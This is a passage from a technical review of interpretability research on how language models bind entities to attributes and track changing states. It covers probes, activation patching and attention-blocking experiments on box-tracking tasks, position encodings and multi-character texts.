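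Much larger amounts of filler did have an effect. On the boxes task with gemma-2-2b-it, the researchers inserted up to 500 tokens of sentences such as "this is a known fact" between each pair of neighboring groups. The mix of signals barely changed until the text exceeded ten times its original length. The lexical signal then weakened, and position and the near misses around it accounted for slightly more of the answers. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger for the second half.

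The loss probably happens when the model looks up the answer, not when it stores the groups. Filler after a group can't change the hidden states in that group, and the loss was largest for the early groups, which have the least filler before them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these changes might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, where models tend to overlook information in the middle of long inputs. The match isn't exact, since most of the damage here was to the first half of the list. The filler also deliberately contained no people or things to track, so ordinary prose of the same length may be harder for models.

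Filler also affects decoding. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* describes a test with two entities, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. At one entity's token, its own colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other entity's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model retrieves the pairing from its source when needed, rather than carrying it along in a lasting store.

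### Newer designs rely less on position

All nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* mark position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. Many newer models instead use different rotations in different layers or have some layers with no rotation. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the last-token swap on 22 models of both kinds, using lists of 20 groups.

They divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive answers combined. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that use the same kind of rotation throughout, and at most 0.53 in all nine that vary it. The gap is narrow, and the two sets of models overlap on some individual tasks. But the extremes are far apart:

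| Model | Rotation | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same in every layer | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Same in every layer | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | Varies by layer | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4 2B | Varies by layer | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% |

The remaining answers matched none of the signals or didn't change after the swap. Position accounted for more answers than any other single signal in all 13 models with uniform rotation, and in none of the others. Enouen and Galhotra describe these 13 models as relying primarily on position. That slightly overstates its role, because in nine of them the lexical and reflexive signals together accounted for more answers than position did.

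These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models, each with 665 million parameters, that other researchers had trained with the same settings. The first uses rotation and long-range attention in every layer, and its ratio was 0.30. In the second, half the layers can attend only to nearby tokens, which did not reduce the ratio (0.40). The third has the same short-range layers but no rotation in its long-range layers, and its ratio was only 0.14. Removing the rotation from the long-range layers therefore seems to cause the shift away from position.

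The small models also differ in the mistakes they make. In one test, Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a key of four words, and asked for one of them. When the keys had two words in common, the model with rotation throughout was right 84.6% of the time and the model without long-range rotation 57.4%. The model without long-range rotation did far better in tasks that asked for several values at once, scoring 80.8% against 35.0% in one of them. These results fit the idea that this model finds items by what they are and so confuses similar ones, but the change in design could also have affected the scores in other ways.

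### Which tokens hold the signals

The swaps so far changed the last token, which shows what the model looks for but not where it finds it. To test that, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran three more swaps on tokens in the passage, using gemma-2-2b-it and the boxes task.

In their example, the original passage puts a pen in box A and then a ball in box Q. They replaced the hidden states at the letters A and Q with the states at the same letters in a second passage. By choosing different second passages, they could change one signal at a time:

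| Signal | Second passage | Question | Answer if the letters carry the signal | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Ball in Q, then pen in A | Which box is the ball in? | A | 12 to 19 |
| Lexical | Ball in A, then pen in Q | Which box is the ball in? | A | 12 to 19 |
| Reflexive | Ball in A, then pen in Q | What is in box Q? | pen | 6 to 12 |

All three swaps worked about as reliably as the ones at the last token. The layers are those where the states at the letters held the information and the model still took it from those states.

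The lexical swap is the most informative about where the model stores which object is in which box. Box A comes first in both passages, and only the object in it differs. If the copied state at A makes the model answer "A" to a question about the ball, that state must contain something that identifies the ball. The reasoning is the same as in Feng and Steinhardt's multiple-choice experiment, but here the passage is a plain list of statements.

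The state at A has to contain something that the word "ball" in the question can match, but "ball" needn't be readable from it. The identity signal that *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* found in attention heads is a match of this kind, and the keys in that study came from the box letters. In the example where the paper breaks down the attention scores, identity contributed more than order, though each also gave some weight to a wrong box.

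The binding ID experiments don't necessarily contradict this. LLaMA-30b placed Bob in Lima after receiving the state at "Peru" from a passage about Dave, but that state may well have contained Dave's identity. The question was about Bob, so nothing in it would have matched "Dave", and the model could still have used the order. Exchanging the IDs probably did put order and identity in conflict, and the model followed the order. But the lists had only two pairs, so each pair was at an end, where the positional signal is strongest.

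In all three new swaps, the information was at the later item in the group. The box letter holds the object's identity for questions about where the object is, and a pointer to the object for questions about what the box contains. In "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", the information is at the word "Thailand", whether the question is where Bob lives or who lives there.

### The route through the question

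Gur-Arieh and colleagues then used attention blocking to follow the signals from the passage to the last token of gemma-2-2b-it. They started with the query token, the word in the question that names the item, and blocked attention in layers 11 to 16:

| Blocked attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Last token to query token | 37% |
| Last token to the token after the query token | 97% |
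| Last token to both | 8% |

The last token thus gets most of the necessary information from the query token. The token after the query token holds a copy of this information, which helps when the query token is unavailable but otherwise makes little difference. This copy also comes from the query token. When the researchers stopped both the last token and the token after the query token from attending to the query token, accuracy fell to 6%.

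The information the query token must collect from the passage depends on the question. If the question is what a box contains, the query token is the box's letter, and it needs the pointer stored at the same letter in the passage. In layers 8 to 12, blocking the query token's attention to that letter and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. Blocking its attention to the other item in the group had no effect. The extra step also explains why the model uses the reflexive signal from the passage in earlier layers than the other two signals.

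If the question is which box an object is in, the query token needs very little information from the passage. Accuracy was still 86% when the token couldn't attend to the correct box in any layer, and 90% when it couldn't attend to any of the items. The word "ball" is enough to start a lexical lookup. In the stories about Bob and Carla, by contrast, the words in the question first pick up ordering IDs from the passage. The blocking covered only the items themselves, so the model may still have obtained some order information from neighbouring tokens, which can also carry IDs.

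### Decoding the place of an item in a long list

Recovering the pairing from an ordering ID requires decoding the right number, which is harder in the middle of a long list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to predict an item's group number from the hidden states at the items and at the last token. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart from the rest, but the middle groups overlapped, and more so as the list grew. If the decoded number is off by one, the attribute is matched with a neighbouring entity, and the mistake can't be detected from the number alone.

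Enouen and Galhotra had more success probing at the box letters in lists of 20. In their small model with rotation in every layer, a probe predicted the box's place with 94.8% accuracy and the object in the box with 99.0%. Even if all the errors about place had been in the middle ten places, the probe would have been right about 90% of the time there. Without rotation in the long-range layers, accuracy fell to 82.7% for the place but was 99.4% for the object.

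However, the model with the 94.8% figure made little use of that information. When the researchers swapped the last token's state, only 17.6% of its answers followed the place, while 56.6% followed the object's identity. A decoder can therefore recover an ordering ID that the model itself relies on only a little for retrieval. For an item in the middle of a long list, the partner's identity is probably better to decode, although this probe chose among only 82 objects.

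## What is put together only at the question

Most of the passages so far state each pairing once, and it stays true to the end. If a later sentence moves an object to another box, the passage may never state what that box now contains, so the model has to infer it. If the model did this before the question, some earlier token would hold the box's current contents. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models often don't infer the contents until the question.

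### Boxes whose contents change

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. A passage describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives up to twelve instructions that add objects, remove them or move them between boxes. It ends with an unfinished statement, such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model must complete. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) explains, a model can copy the answer from the opening description if no instruction affects the box in question, so only questions about the other boxes test whether it follows changes.

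Tang and colleagues worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B or Gemma-2-2B. They compared three accounts of how a model might find the answer:

- It updates a record of all the boxes after every sentence.
- It waits for the question, then works through the changes to that one box in order, layer by layer, at the last token.
- It waits for the question, then gathers all the relevant information at the last token in parallel.

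If the first account were right, someone could read the contents of every box from a single state near the end of the passage.

### Probes at the last token and at the box numbers

Tang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token, "the". One set predicted which box each of 100 objects was in, and another predicted whether each object was in the box being asked about. They scored these probes only on objects the passage mentions, since the others are easy to rule out.

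In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while those for the queried box reached nearly 90% (chance is about 50%). Other probes could detect which objects the passage had mentioned. So the last token seems to hold the contents of the queried box and a rough record of the other objects mentioned, but not where those objects are.

This doesn't rule out a running record, because the model could keep one at earlier tokens. A natural place is the box number at the end of each instruction, which can draw on everything up to that point. Probes for the current contents of that box did badly there:

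| Token in CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Objects in the box that the probes found | Objects the probes placed in the box that were really there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last token | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The accuracies in the first column are misleading because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so a probe can score well by nearly always predicting "absent". The other two columns show that these probes can read the contents reasonably well only from the last token.

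However, the probes at the box numbers used only the model's final layer, which Tang and colleagues chose because the last token was easiest to decode in late layers. Earlier tokens may well hold their information in earlier layers. A further experiment partly addresses this limitation. Probes at the box number in an instruction could predict what that instruction had done, most accurately in early layers, but the same kind of probe did hardly better than chance when trained to predict the results of all the instructions so far.

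To test the layer-by-layer account, they trained probes at the last token to predict what the box had contained before its most recent changes. If the model worked through the changes in order, decoding accuracy should peak in earlier layers for these earlier contents than for the final ones. Both were decodable in about the same layers, but the earlier contents less accurately. The earlier contents overlap with the final ones, which could explain why the probes could decode them at all. These results favour the third account, in which the model gathers the information in parallel.

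The probing experiments used prompts without worked examples, and the models performed poorly on such prompts. Without them, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in at most 28.5% of cases, depending on the number of changes. Adding two worked examples raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on questions with one relevant change from 28.8% to 91.3%. The probes for earlier contents avoid part of this problem because Tang and colleagues evaluated them only on passages for which the model had answered correctly.

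The artificial format may also make the task harder. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested models on short, natural-sounding stories in which objects move from place to place. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right about where an object ended up, while people who had to write down the answer were right 75% of the time. This shows that models can follow changes, but they may not need a running record, because the last sentence that moves an object may be enough to locate it.

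### A worked example

Suppose a passage starts with an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1, and three instructions follow. If Tang and colleagues are right, the tokens need to hold only this much:

| Sentence | Contents of Box 1 afterwards | What the tokens hold |
|---|---|---|
| The peach is in Box 1. | peach | "1": the peach is here |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | peach, watch | "1": the watch is here |
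| Remove the peach from Box 1. | watch | "peach": removed |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | watch, apple | "apple": removed; final "1": the apple is here |

When the model reaches "Box 1 contains the", the last token can collect the three objects linked to Box 1, and the mark at "peach" lowers the peach's score, leaving the watch and the apple. The final "1" in the last instruction comes after everything relevant, so it could hold "watch, apple", but the model can answer correctly even if that token doesn't.

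This shortcut works because the order of these three instructions doesn't affect the result. It would be less reliable if the passage removed the peach and later put it back. The apple is already difficult because it carries a mark for removal although it is now in Box 1, so the link at the final "1" has to outweigh that mark.

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, also found that the facts needed to work out an object's location were easier to recover than the location itself. In these stories, people pick up objects, walk to other rooms and put the objects down. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's state at the end of a sentence correctly identified an object's current location only 42.0% of the time. Liu then built a decoder that went through the states sentence by sentence, decoded where each person was and who held each object, and combined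 the two by a fixed rule. This decoder located objects correctly 98.1% of the time.

But the decoder did just as well (98.5%) when given only the input vectors for the words in each sentence, before the model had processed them. The decoder could evidently do the tracking itself, so its success doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B had computed where anything was.

### Adding an object

CodeLlama-13B seems to link a newly added object to its box in much the same way as an object from the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads responsible for each and found the same four stages as in the circuit Prakash and colleagues had earlier found for boxes. Many of the heads at the last token were the same for both kinds of object. The heads that collect information at the box number in the passage were mostly different, but each group could largely replace the other. At the last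 token, the model also used much the same subspace for the order of both kinds of object.

However, CodeLlama-13B often failed to gather all the pieces. When a box held objects from the description and an instruction had added more, the model listed the full contents only about 19% of the time, usually giving either the original objects or the new ones. Its first word was still right in 91% of cases, and the circuit experiments tested only that word.

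### The removal tag

Removing an object is harder to handle in this way, because the text still contains the sentence that put it in the box. Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for an object with and without an instruction to remove it. In CodeLlama-13B, the instruction raised the scores of most objects in the passage, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, though not as far, when the instruction removed it from a box other than the one in the question.

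They suspected that the model tags the object as removed, and used another set of probes to look for this tag. For every combination of box and object, a probe predicted whether the object was in the box, had been removed from it or had never been there. These probes worked well both at the object's token and at the box number, especially around layers 5 to 10.

They then erased the directions that the probes used, one token and one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's token in an early layer made the model name the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number didn't, so the model apparently doesn't use the removal information that a probe can decode there. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. For objects that an instruction had added, intervening at the box number was more effective.

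One-way attention may explain why the removal tag affects every box. In "Remove the hat from Box 0", the word "hat" comes before the box number, so its state can record that the hat is being removed, but not from which box. A later token that reads this tag will lower the hat's score whichever box the question is about. The wording therefore probably contributes to the effect. Sentences like "From Box 0, remove the hat" would be a useful test, because there the tag could include the box.

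The original task does not expose this weakness because each object is in only one box, so once an instruction removes the hat from that box, no box contains a hat.

### Errors that the tag predicts

Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 passages of each of three kinds in which a tag that applies everywhere should cause mistakes. The error rate is how often the model wrongly left out the object. They then tried to repair these errors by erasing the tag at the object's token in the removal instruction. The repair rate is how often this made the model include the object again when they used the best layer.

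| Passage and question | Error rate, CodeLlama-13B | Error rate, Llama-3.1-70B | Repair rate, CodeLlama-13B | Repair rate, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

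The passages with two pills are the clearest test. The hat instruction makes no sense as written, so a reader might also leave out the hat, assuming that the box number is wrong. The pill instruction makes sense, but the model still often leaves out a pill that nobody has touched. Erasing the tag fixes about three quarters of these errors, which is good evidence that the tag causes most of them.

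The account does not fully explain the results on the peach passages. Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever made this mistake, so it must have some way to let the later instruction override the tag. Its repair rate means little because it made so few errors. The repair mostly failed in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model also has to determine which instruction came last, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that.

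### When a model needs a running state

Gathering works fairly well for boxes because every instruction names the object and the box. It is less suitable when a text mentions a change without giving the result. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave models a history of commands in a small file system. The history included occasional messages that a file's lock had been switched, without stating whether the file was now locked. To determine this, the model has to combine the last stated value with all the switches since.

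Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B distinguished locked from unlocked files with a score of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) if the files had not been switched since their last stated value. After an odd number of switches, the score fell to 0.28, so the model tended to give the outdated value. It rose to 0.77 when the model first wrote out its reasoning. Probes on the hidden states also became less reliable after switches, which suggests that no token held a dependable up-to-date value for the model to retrieve.

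They also found that the information the model gathers depends on what it has to produce. When they asked whether a file was locked, the answer depended mostly on the middle-layer states at the question's tokens. When the model had to issue a command instead, the states in the earlier history mattered much more. We may therefore learn little from the contents of a question token about what the model will do with the same passage when nobody asks that question.

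Other experiments did find running states. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a 2025 study of models trained on sequences of reorderings, the model's hidden state at each position can hold the result of the steps so far. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found running states in six ordinary language models without any special training. They gave the models long sequences of letters from a random process with a few hidden states. The best prediction of the next letter depends on how likely each of the process's hidden states is, given all the letters so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities well from the model's internal state at individual letters (the best $R^2$ was between 0.83 and 0.99), and changing the probabilities encoded there affected the model's predictions.

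The difference is probably that the letter sequences require an up-to-date estimate at every token. In the passages about boxes, the model can predict most words without knowing what any box contains. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that each instruction names its objects, so the model can find them in the text later.

Arithmetic resembles the boxes in this respect. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B adds the first two numbers in a sum such as 42 + 20 + 15 before it reaches the end. They replaced the states in roughly the first half of the layers with averages that contained no information about the other numbers in the sum. They then let only the last token read from the others, and only in two layers. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it could normally solve. It therefore doesn't need to store the result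 of 42 + 20 at an earlier token, though it might still do so in an ordinary run.

### Fetching a name in the late layers

After the model has found the right place in a passage, it still has to copy the word from there to the last token. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this step in Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They used the names of 100 famous people in five short prompts. One prompt states that Einstein is my friend and then asks for my friend's name.

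To find which layers copy the name to the last token, researchers gave that token access to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. They inserted the name's hidden state from the start of the window into a run where another word replaced the name. At the end of the window, they moved the last token's state into a fresh run, also without the name. If the model still answered "Einstein", the last token must have picked up the name inside the window.

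Windows in the first half of the model never worked. Success was high around layer 20, dropped around layer 24 and generally recovered towards the end. When He and colleagues did the reverse, blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time, the most damaging windows were in the same two regions. This agrees with the stories about Bob and Carla, where the drink itself reached the last token only in the later layers.

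For factual recall, by contrast, Hochman and colleagues found that models had usually finished the necessary processing at the entity's own tokens by the early to middle layers, and that most facts have at least one backup route through deeper layers. The two results concern different steps, preparing information at the entity and reading a name from it, but they show that the best layer for decoding a fact about Einstein may be a poor guide to the layer where the model copies "Einstein".

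### How the surrounding tokens help

He and colleagues also tested the tokens that come after the name, such as the words of the question, which they call context tokens. For this they needed to stop one token from reading another without disturbing anything else. Ordinary attention blocking acts before the softmax, so the attention that would have gone to the blocked token $y$ spreads over the remaining tokens. He and colleagues instead set the weight to zero after the softmax. The two methods give position $r$ these inputs:

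$$\text{before the softmax: } \sum_{c \neq y} \frac{A_{rc}}{1 - A_{ry}}\, v_c \qquad\qquad \text{after the softmax: } \sum_{c \neq y} A_{rc}\, v_c$$

The second method leaves every other token's contribution in that layer unchanged, so any change in the answer comes from the missing information and not from extra attention to irrelevant tokens.

The first intervention stopped the context tokens from reading the name, but left the last token free to read both the name and the context. In almost half the cases, the model then gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". It could apparently still identify the person, but not the exact words the prompt had used.

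In two of the five prompts, the model often failed to identify the person at all. In one of these, it had to pick the person's name from a list of an apple, a mouse, Nobel and a flute, and it answered "Mouse". The last token attended much less to the name in these prompts, and restoring that attention to its usual strength made nearly all the answers name the right person again. So the context tokens seem to help the last token find the name. Letting them read the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, was enough to bring back many of the exact answers.

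### Do the context tokens store the name?

The context tokens might also hold a copy of the name. He and colleagues tested this by stopping the last token from reading the name directly, while letting the context tokens read it as usual. If the context tokens held a usable copy, the model could have retrieved the name from them, but almost all its answers were wrong. He and colleagues conclude that context tokens generally guide attention to the name without storing it.

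It is safer to conclude that, in these prompts, the last token could not get the name from the context. A context token might hold the name in a form that the copying heads don't read, and a probe or an inspection prompt might still recover it. There was also little need for a second copy, because the name was only a sentence or two away. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiments with images, by contrast, tokens in the question held a copy of the answer, and the model used that copy when it couldn't read the image directly.

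He and colleagues found an exception. When they added "a physicist" after "Einstein", or an accurate profession after the other names, the model recovered noticeably more names without access to the names themselves, though it still failed in most cases. Descriptions of someone else didn't help, and "a human" made almost no difference. They infer that a description can store the name if it is correct and closely associated with the person.

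They argue that the model can't have guessed, since "a physicist" fits Newton as well as Einstein. But Einstein is an obvious guess for a physicist, and most of the people on the list are about as famous. Guessing would also account for the other two results, because a wrong profession suggests the wrong person and "a human" suggests nobody in particular. A better control would also stop information from the name reaching the description, so that any names the model still got right would have to be guesses.

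The test also provides little evidence about attributes. Most of the prompts mention only one person, so the model has no pairs to keep apart, and the answer is a word it can copy. In the passage about Alice and Bob, the full stop after "Thailand" could hold a mark for the second person without holding either name, and a test that checks only for a copied name would not detect it. A context token might also hold a fact about Einstein, such as his profession, but not his name. Testing this would require asking about the profession while blocking access to the name.

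## Probing later tokens: information present but not always used

A token after "Einstein" may hold a fact about him even if the model can't retrieve his name from that token. Researchers usually look for such facts with probes. An influential early study used probes on bidirectional models, which can store facts at tokens where left-to-right models can't.

### Probes on two-way encoders

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, which each have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the whole input into hidden states, and each input token can attend to all the others, including later ones. The decoder generates the output from those states.

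In one of Li and colleagues' datasets, each text gives the starting contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, for example "the first beaker has 2 green", followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers fine-tuned BART and T5 to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents. The probe used only the encoder's states at the beaker's opening description, yet it was right for 75.0% of beakers in BART and 75.5% in T5.

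In a one-way model, the state at "green" couldn't reflect the instructions, which come later, so a probe there could recover only the starting contents. Those were still correct for 62.7% of the beakers. In a two-way encoder, "green" can attend to a later instruction to drain the beaker.

Li and colleagues also trained probes on single tokens. Probes on the colour words in a beaker's own description worked best. Probes on tokens from other beakers' descriptions did barely better than always guessing the most common final state, which scores 32.4%.

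In the second dataset, which came from a text-based game about rooms and objects, the information was much less local. Probes that read an object's state from its own mentions scored 91.3% in BART and 94.6% in T5. Probes that read it from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object still scored 88.9% and 93.2%. So a probe on the word "key" could correctly predict the state of the chest.

### What the beaker probes had detected

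Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed these results and found that most of the success came from easy cases. In addition to the 62.7% of beakers that ended as they had started, 24.9% started with liquid and ended up empty. A single instruction to drain a beaker reveals its final state, whatever it held before. The probe was right in 86.8% of the cases in these two groups, but in only 3.1% of the remaining cases, where it needed to combine the starting contents with the instructions.

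The game data had a similar weakness. Some facts were the same in every game, and even for the others, always giving the most common answer from the training data scored 88.5%. The high scores at the wrong object's tokens may therefore be due in large part to facts that a probe can predict without information from the text.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use these states. They wrote two texts with the same opening, after which one text describes draining the first beaker and the other describes draining the second. In the encoder's states for the first text, they replaced those at the second beaker's opening description with the corresponding states from the other text. If the decoder used the inserted states, it should treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions that need liquid from either. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions were consistent with both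 beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when the decoder received the unmixed states of either text. The figures for BART were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

Kim and Schuster object that the inserted beaker was always empty. The experiment shows that the word "drain" affected the states at the opening description, but it does not show that these states hold a beaker's contents in general.

This objection doesn't apply to the result about location, because the states at an early description reflected a later instruction and the decoder used them. In one-way models, the states at an early token can't reflect later text, but these models can still follow changes. Drożdż and Heilbron found that a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters matched people on the study's stories about moving objects. Such a model has to get the outcome from the tokens that describe the change or from later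 ones.

### Eight characters and 32 full stops

Later tokens in a one-way model can hold information about several entities at once. In experiments from April 2026, researchers tested how much of this information a probe can separate. They gave Qwen3-32B texts that introduce eight characters in turn, with four sentences about each that convey a trait through habits, such as waking at dawn without an alarm.

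The researchers recorded the hidden state in layer 45 of 64 at every full stop, which gave 32 states per text. From each state, they tried to predict the trait of every character introduced so far.

An ordinary linear probe has one set of directions, with one direction per trait:

$$\hat{y}_t = f(h_t), \qquad f(h) = Wh + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at full stop $t$, and the probe predicts the trait with the highest score. The formula doesn't specify whose trait the probe should return. At the end of Bob's description, the probe gives a single answer, so if Alice and Bob have different traits, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

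The multi-slot probe has several sets of directions, called slots, and learns which to use for which character. In outline, its prediction for character $e$ at full stop $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_{t,e} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{t,e,k}\, f_k(h_t), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{t,e,k} = 1$$

Each $f_k$ is a linear classifier with its own weights $W_k$. The routing probability $\pi_{t,e,k}$ determines how much the prediction relies on slot $k$. All the characters share the same slots, so if one slot is good at decoding the attributes of the character being described, the probe can use it for Alice at the full stops of Alice's sentences and for Bob at the full stops of Bob's.

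Accuracy rose steeply with the second slot and then levelled off:

| Number of slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 58.2% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

These figures look low because they average over every character introduced so far. With eight characters, there are 36 ways to pair the character being described with either itself or an earlier one. Only eight of these pairs concern the current character, so a probe that read that character perfectly and guessed the rest at random would score 22% plus its correct guesses. Reading the previous character perfectly as well would raise the 22% to 42%.

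### The current-entity and prior-entity slots

The probe learned to use one slot for the current character and another for the previous one. It read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well. Accuracy dropped sharply for characters further back, except the first, whose trait remained readable throughout the text. Much of the gain from the third slot came from this first character.

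At the end of Bob's description, the hidden state therefore contains Bob's trait in the current-entity slot and a copy of Alice's trait in the prior-entity slot. The weights of the two slots were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so knowing the direction for "Bob is tall" barely helps to find the direction for "the character before Bob is tall".

Training partly explains the low correlation, since each classifier does better if it ignores the other character. But two classifiers could not have separated the characters if the model had encoded both characters' traits along the same directions. The gain from 29.7% to 47.0% is therefore better evidence for separate slots than the correlation is.

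The researchers also checked whether the design of the probe had produced the pattern. They trained a separate classifier for every pairing of a full stop and a character, with no shared slots. The same characters were readable at the same places, though overall accuracy was lower (50.3%), probably because each classifier had less data. This result also makes it less likely that the older characters' traits sit in further slots that the main probe missed. Those traits could still be present in a form that no linear classifier can read.

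When the user and the model took turns describing characters in a conversation, the probe again found a current-entity slot and a prior-entity slot, with almost the same accuracy as before (46.9% with two slots). Further slots appeared for characters that the same speaker had described earlier, but these varied between model families. The clean structure broke down when one turn described several characters. Ordinary text often describes several characters together, so the two slots may be harder to find in it.

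The probe found no special place for the user or the model when they described themselves instead of a third party. The researchers suggest that slots might let a model hold a user's opinion alongside its own, which could help detect flattery or deception, but they did not test this.

Other researchers found a similar split in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using conversations between two speakers in different moods. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were much the same whether the user or the model was speaking. The directions for the other speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to these. As with the slots, the model seems to represent a person's role at that point in the text rather than their identity.

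### When the model uses the copy

To test whether Qwen3-32B uses the prior-entity slot, the researchers changed the slot's contents and asked different kinds of question. They used shorter lists, with one trait per sentence. One list describes Zed as strong, Alice as tall, Bob as cool, Carol as funny, David as brave and Elaine as organized, in that order.

They changed either the tokens that describe a character, where the trait is in the current-entity slot, or the tokens of the next character, where the copy is:

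| Question | Effect of changing the character's own tokens | Effect of changing the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large | Clear |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Unclear | Clear |
| Is anyone tall? | Large | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Large | None |

For the first question, they wrote a second list that swapped Alice and Carol, along with their traits, so that David came right after Alice. They then copied the states from Bob's and David's sentences in this list into the original run. These sentences had the same wording and positions in both lists, so the copied states differed from the originals only in what they contained about earlier characters. The score for "David" rose relative to the score for "Bob", the correct answer in the original.

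So the model seems to answer by searching for a token marked "the previous character is Alice". In terms of lookbacks, that mark is the address, and the name "Bob" is the payload. Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values, as expected if the copied states mainly help the model find the right token.

### Detecting opposite traits

For the test with opposite traits, the researchers added a vector to the state at "cool" instead of copying in a state from another list. The vector changes only what the state encodes about the previous character. A state copied from a list where Alice is uncool might also have carried over the conclusion that Alice and Bob clash.

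To build it, they averaged the states at the trait words in 1,000 random lists. The direction for a previous character with trait $x$ is the average over all places where the preceding character had that trait:

$$v^{\text{prior}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_i \mid x_{i-1} = x\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the state at character $i$'s trait word, and $x_{i-1}$ is the trait of the character before. At "cool", the researchers removed the direction for a tall predecessor and added the one for an uncool predecessor:

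$$\Delta = \lambda\left(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\right)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 because stronger changes confused the model. With larger values it sometimes reported that Bob's trait was unknown.

Adding this vector to the input of the MLPs made the model more likely to answer that the list contained a conflict, and subtracting it made that answer less likely. Adding it to the keys and values, which later tokens read, did not make the model report a conflict. The MLPs at Bob's trait word therefore seem to compare the two slots at that token, and later tokens don't need to retrieve Alice's trait from there to make the comparison.

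In this test, the question about conflicts came before the list, so comparing neighbours while reading the list would help the model answer it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would make these comparisons without seeing the question first.

The matching test on Alice's own tokens is hard to interpret because changing her trait in either direction made the model report a conflict more often. Both changes probably disturbed the model in some general way.

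### When the model ignores the copy

The original list contained no tall character, while in a second list Alice was tall. When the model was asked whether anyone is tall, copying the states of Alice's sentence from the second list into the original moved its answer towards "yes". Copying the states of Bob's sentence had virtually no effect, although the earlier results suggest that a probe could read from those states that the previous character is tall.

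This is the clearest evidence that the model does not use the copy for such questions. Nothing else in the list indicated a tall character, so even a weak contribution from Bob's tokens should have raised the score for "yes".

To test the question about the tall character's name, the researchers used two lists in which Alice and Carol had swapped traits. Copying the model's states from one list to the other at Alice's and Carol's own sentences switched the answer between the two names, but copying them at the sentences that followed, about Bob and David, did not. In the second case, the original information was still available at Alice's and Carol's tokens, so the copied states would have had to outweigh it. The researchers also mention that changing the prior-entity slot had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

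A probable reason is that a query for "tall" should lead to Alice. If the copy at Bob's tokens matched the query equally well, the model might return Bob's name. Storing the copy along different directions avoids this, because a query that matches "this character is tall" will mostly fail to match "the previous character is tall".

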